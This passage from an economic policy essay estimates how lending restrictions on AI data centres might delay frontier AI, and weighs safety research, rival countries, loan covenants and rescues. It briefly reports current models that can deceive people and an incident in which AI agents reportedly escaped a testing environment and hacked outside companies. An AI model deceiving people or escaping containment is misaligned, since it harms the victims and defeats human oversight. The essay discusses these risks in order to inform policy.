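Epoch AI's current figures support the growth rate. They show new capacity growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The 40 per cent debt share matches the Morgan Stanley forecast that Van Nieuwerburgh cites, but the true share may now be higher. *The economics of the AI boom*, a personal research page, estimates that companies will spend about $786 billion in 2026, including about $140 billion off the hyperscalers' balance sheets. Adding the $305 billion of hyperscaler bonds that the Bank of England expected gives $445 billion of debt, or 57 per cent of spending. This is probably too high, since companies may use some of the money to repay old loans or hold it as cash.

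Most of the additional debt is in bonds, which supervisors can do little about. If they can influence only the off-balance-sheet part, that is 31 per cent of the debt, or 18 per cent of all spending. The original assumptions gave 20 per cent, so supervisors can still influence only about the same fraction of the buildout, even though companies have borrowed far more.

A 30 per cent cut in lending is also optimistic. After the 2006 American guidance on property lending, lending at the affected banks grew only about 4.6 percentage points a year more slowly than it otherwise would have. The second row of the table uses the current figures and a 10 per cent cut. Every other row changes the original example only as described.

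| Assumption | Fall in spending | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.4% | 10 days |
| Current figures and a 10% cut in lending | 0.7% | 3 days |
| Other sources replace 90% of the lost lending | 0.6% | 2 days |
| Nobody replaces any of it | 6% | 25 days |
| Regulators can reach all the debt | 4.8% | 20 days |
| Regulators stop all the lending they can reach | 8% | 33 days |
| All debt disappears and nobody replaces it | 40% | Nearly 7 months |

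The replacement share matters most because it is so uncertain, and lowering it from 90 per cent to zero makes the delay ten times as long. It is probably close to 90 per cent for hyperscalers, because a 2.4 per cent fall in 2026 spending is about $19 billion, less than a quarter of what Alphabet raised in its share sale.

The delay could be shorter than the table shows. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make the same chips about 3.5 times as useful each year. If that continued regardless of how many chips researchers had, the delay would fall from ten days to four. A lending rule also leaves existing chips in place, so a year after the rule began, the delay would be only about six days.

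The delay could also be longer, because outside debt mostly pays for buildings and power. A shortage of loans might leave a company with chips and nowhere to install them, at least until it moved some of its cash into construction.

The larger uncertainty is whether the restriction lowers spending once or slows its growth every year. If hyperscalers could spend only what their businesses earned, their spending would grow by 23 per cent a year instead of 70. Epoch estimates that chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so new capacity would grow about 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. The companies would need almost three and a half years to reach the level they would otherwise reach in two. A delay of more than a year would matter a great deal, but it would require closing the bond market, the stock market and private credit to these companies at the same time, which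 no financial regulator can do.

### What extra time is worth

Amodei argues that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make models reliably pursue the goals people give them. In his view, a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. They can learn more from current models, which can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks.

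The value of the extra time from slower development depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes the danger of having a model in use, which accumulates every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which comes with each advance. Slower development prolongs the first danger without removing the second, so it makes people safer only if researchers learn enough in the meantime to outweigh the longer exposure.

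Gan's scenario covers the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of losing control of AI. These figures are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a second paper based on the same scenario, a year of ordinary safety research reduces the later danger at each level of capability by almost two thirds.

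At that rate, ten more days of research before the dangerous period would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 74, and the five-month delay would lower it to about 60. If safety research were half as productive, the five months would lower it only to about 68. Even a one-point reduction would be worth a lot, but the calculation assumes that laboratories keep doing safety research at the usual rate when money is tight.

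### Cheap chips after a crash

One advantage of restricting loans over telling developers to pause is that it slows the accumulation of chips, which leaves less spare capacity to speed up development later. In Gan's scenario, companies keep adding chips during a pause, and capacity quadruples in a year. A laboratory that starts a year late can then follow its original development path with an eighth of its chips instead of half. If it also uses the remaining chips for research, it can advance faster than it would have without the pause.

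A crash would be different, because the chips would already exist and creditors would want to earn something from them before they became obsolete. Capacity already moves quickly to whoever can pay. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch. xAI had used these sites to develop its own models. If many neoclouds failed together, the leading laboratories could rent their chips at a discount and get more computing power for the same money.

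A crash may not speed up frontier AI for long, because investors would probably give the laboratories less money and the cheap chips would soon be out of date. But capacity would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, chips added in the latest year make up about 60 per cent of the total. Spending the same amount the next year on chips that were 30 per cent more cost-effective would still raise total capacity by nearly 80 per cent.

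### Which developers would gain

Tighter credit favours companies with cash, so it could leave fewer developers at the frontier. This could make AI safer, because a government would have fewer companies to inspect and each would have less reason to rush a release ahead of a rival. But the remaining companies would have more power, and how much cash a company has is a poor guide to how carefully it tests its models. A restriction that ruined a cautious laboratory and spared a careless one could make AI less safe.

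Surviving laboratories might also spend less on safety. Research in other industries suggests this is a real danger. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found in 2016 that injuries at American workplaces rose as a company's debt increased and after its cash flow fell. AI laboratories have neglected safety commitments even when money was plentiful. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control highly capable AI. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, said when he left in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team.

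Amodei believes competition can improve safety, because researchers prefer to work for companies with good safety practices and rivals then copy those practices. This may continue during a credit squeeze, since talented researchers would still be scarce. But a laboratory that can't afford both a safety experiment and its next model has a reason to postpone the experiment, because it hopes the model will bring in revenue.

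### Rivals abroad

American credit rules would not slow Chinese developers, and they could narrow the American lead. In Gan's paper on international agreements, a rival six months behind needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped completely, because about four fifths of the rival's initial progress comes from copying the leader's methods. A ten-day delay would hardly affect a six-month lead, but a five-month delay could erase much of it, although the leader would still be advancing.

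Gan also finds that rules reducing the danger from the leading country's own models can increase the danger worldwide. This happens when the rules slow the leader late in the race, just as models become most capable, and let the rival catch up. A lending limit would probably spread the delay more evenly over time, which is safer in this respect, though regulators could not choose when the delay came.

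Chinese AI companies have much less money than their American competitors. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. But the Chinese state could make up some of the difference, and a shortage of advanced chips may limit these companies more than a shortage of money.

### When financial rules tighten

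Financial supervisors tighten rules when loans look risky, which may not be when AI models look dangerous. A model that can do the work of skilled engineers brings in revenue, which makes loans to its developer's suppliers safer. The same abilities could help the model attack computer systems or escape human control. Epoch reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which a bank examiner would have seen as good news for Anthropic's suppliers and their lenders.

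In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The incident was a serious warning about frontier AI, but it gave supervisors little reason to expect losses on data centre loans. By October lenders had become more cautious because they already held so much AI debt, not because of the incident.

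Supervisors also loosen rules in a slump, when firms and households need credit. The Bank of England cut its countercyclical buffer to zero in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and China eased its limits on property lending once developers began to fail. If AI companies ran into trouble, regulators would face similar pressure to loosen their rules. Restrictions would then be weakest during the recovery, when laboratories could again afford to expand and chips might be cheap.

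A supervisor could avoid the mismatch by tying capital charges to the abilities of new models. But then it would need to evaluate those models, and the charge would no longer depend on the quality of the loans. If a government could measure dangerous abilities well enough to set capital charges, it could regulate the developer directly.

### Proposals to slow developers directly

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the American government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*), but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI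 supported the effort and said the world might eventually need to slow the rate of progress (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

No company wants to slow down alone, because its rivals may carry on. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma. A limit on bank loans would not solve it, because developers with enough cash could continue without loans. An agreement or a law could bind all developers.

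Amodei's plan of September 2026 starts with independent evaluators who would work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, and check whether it was keeping its promises. He took the idea partly from bank supervision, where examiners sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with China.

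In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation that would also require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would set a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance. Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic has meanwhile begun to slow itself voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

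| Measure | What triggers it | What it delays | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending restriction in the original example | Doubts about loans | New computing capacity | About 10 days |
| Anthropic's voluntary wait | Completion of a model that advances the frontier | Use of that model to improve later ones | 14 days |
| Waiting period in Amodei's proposed law | Completion of a much stronger model | Use of that model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days |
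| Anthropic's training delay | The company's own concerns about security and alignment | Training of its next model | At least six weeks |
| AI Futures Project's lag on research models | Applies continuously | Use of new models in AI research | Nine months in its example |

The lengths are not fully comparable, because a laboratory that waits 14 days before using a new model in research can keep using its previous model, so its next release may slip by less than 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait hopelessly short. Even over six generations of models, the number he uses, the waits would total only 84 days.

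Anthropic's six-week delay is still about four times as long as the delay from the hypothetical lending restriction, and the company chose it on its own, without any new law. Developers could also use such a pause for specific safety work, whereas a chip shortage would affect both safety experiments and capability research.

The direct proposals also have weaknesses. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on terms set by the company that is winning. Anthropic can also end its voluntary measures at any time. A law would address much of this objection if Congress passed one and gave an independent agency the power to enforce it.

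### Safety conditions in loan contracts

Lenders could make safety a condition of a loan without stopping construction. Loan contracts usually contain covenants, which are promises about what the borrower will and won't do. A lender financing a data centre could require any laboratory using it to admit independent evaluators, publish its safety tests and report serious incidents. If the borrower broke a covenant, the lender could refuse the next instalment, charge more or demand repayment.

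Banks already attach conditions like these for environmental reasons. Under the Equator Principles, which a group of banks adopted in 2003, lenders assess the environmental and social risks of large projects and write the borrower's commitments into the loan contract. In a sustainability-linked loan, the interest rate changes, usually by less than a tenth of a percentage point, depending on whether the borrower meets agreed targets. On the $10 billion data centre loan used earlier, a change of 0.05 percentage points would be $5 million a year, which a frontier developer would hardly notice.

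A lender's threat to withhold money would matter more during construction. But a lender that stopped paying might be left with a half-finished building as security, so it would be tempted to accept excuses. The borrower may also have no control over the AI laboratory. At Hyperion, Meta is both the tenant and the AI developer, so its lease could include a safety clause. If a property developer leases a campus to Oracle, and Oracle rents the chips to OpenAI, the clause has to appear in every contract linking the lender to OpenAI.

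Hyperscalers could reject the conditions and sell bonds instead. Neoclouds would find it harder to refuse, particularly when money was scarce, but many of them serve businesses that do not train frontier models. Conditions would work best if most large lenders adopted the same ones and had independent evaluators check compliance, because bankers are poorly equipped to judge a safety test. American bank regulators would struggle to require such conditions under their current rules, but lenders can adopt them voluntarily.

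### Pressure for a public rescue

A crash could lead the government itself to lend to AI companies. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could help pay for chips, then quickly withdrew the remark. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that other companies would replace any that failed.

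His argument works better for one failed laboratory than for a collapse that ruined many suppliers and hurt life insurers. Officials might also fear losing ground to China. The American government has rescued large companies before, and in August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chip maker Intel, which was struggling but had not failed.

A rescue would give the government unusual influence over developers. When airlines accepted federal support during the pandemic, they had to limit job cuts and stop buying back their own shares. The government could similarly require a rescued laboratory to admit evaluators or observe a waiting period between models. But it would be negotiating in a hurry, and would probably care most about jobs and financial markets. If it took shares in return, it would also profit from faster growth. A rescue designed to keep data centres running could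 undo any slowdown the crash had caused.

If lenders expect a rescue, that can also speed up building beforehand. Suppose a lender thinks a $10 billion loan has a 20 per cent chance of default, and that it would lose half its money in a default. Its expected loss is $1 billion. If it thinks the government would cover the loss half of the time, its expected loss falls to $500 million, and it can charge the developer less.

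Ordinary financial regulation could reduce this subsidy. If banks and insurers had enough capital to survive an AI bust, the government could more easily let data centre lenders lose money. Lenders who expected this would be more careful about what they financed.
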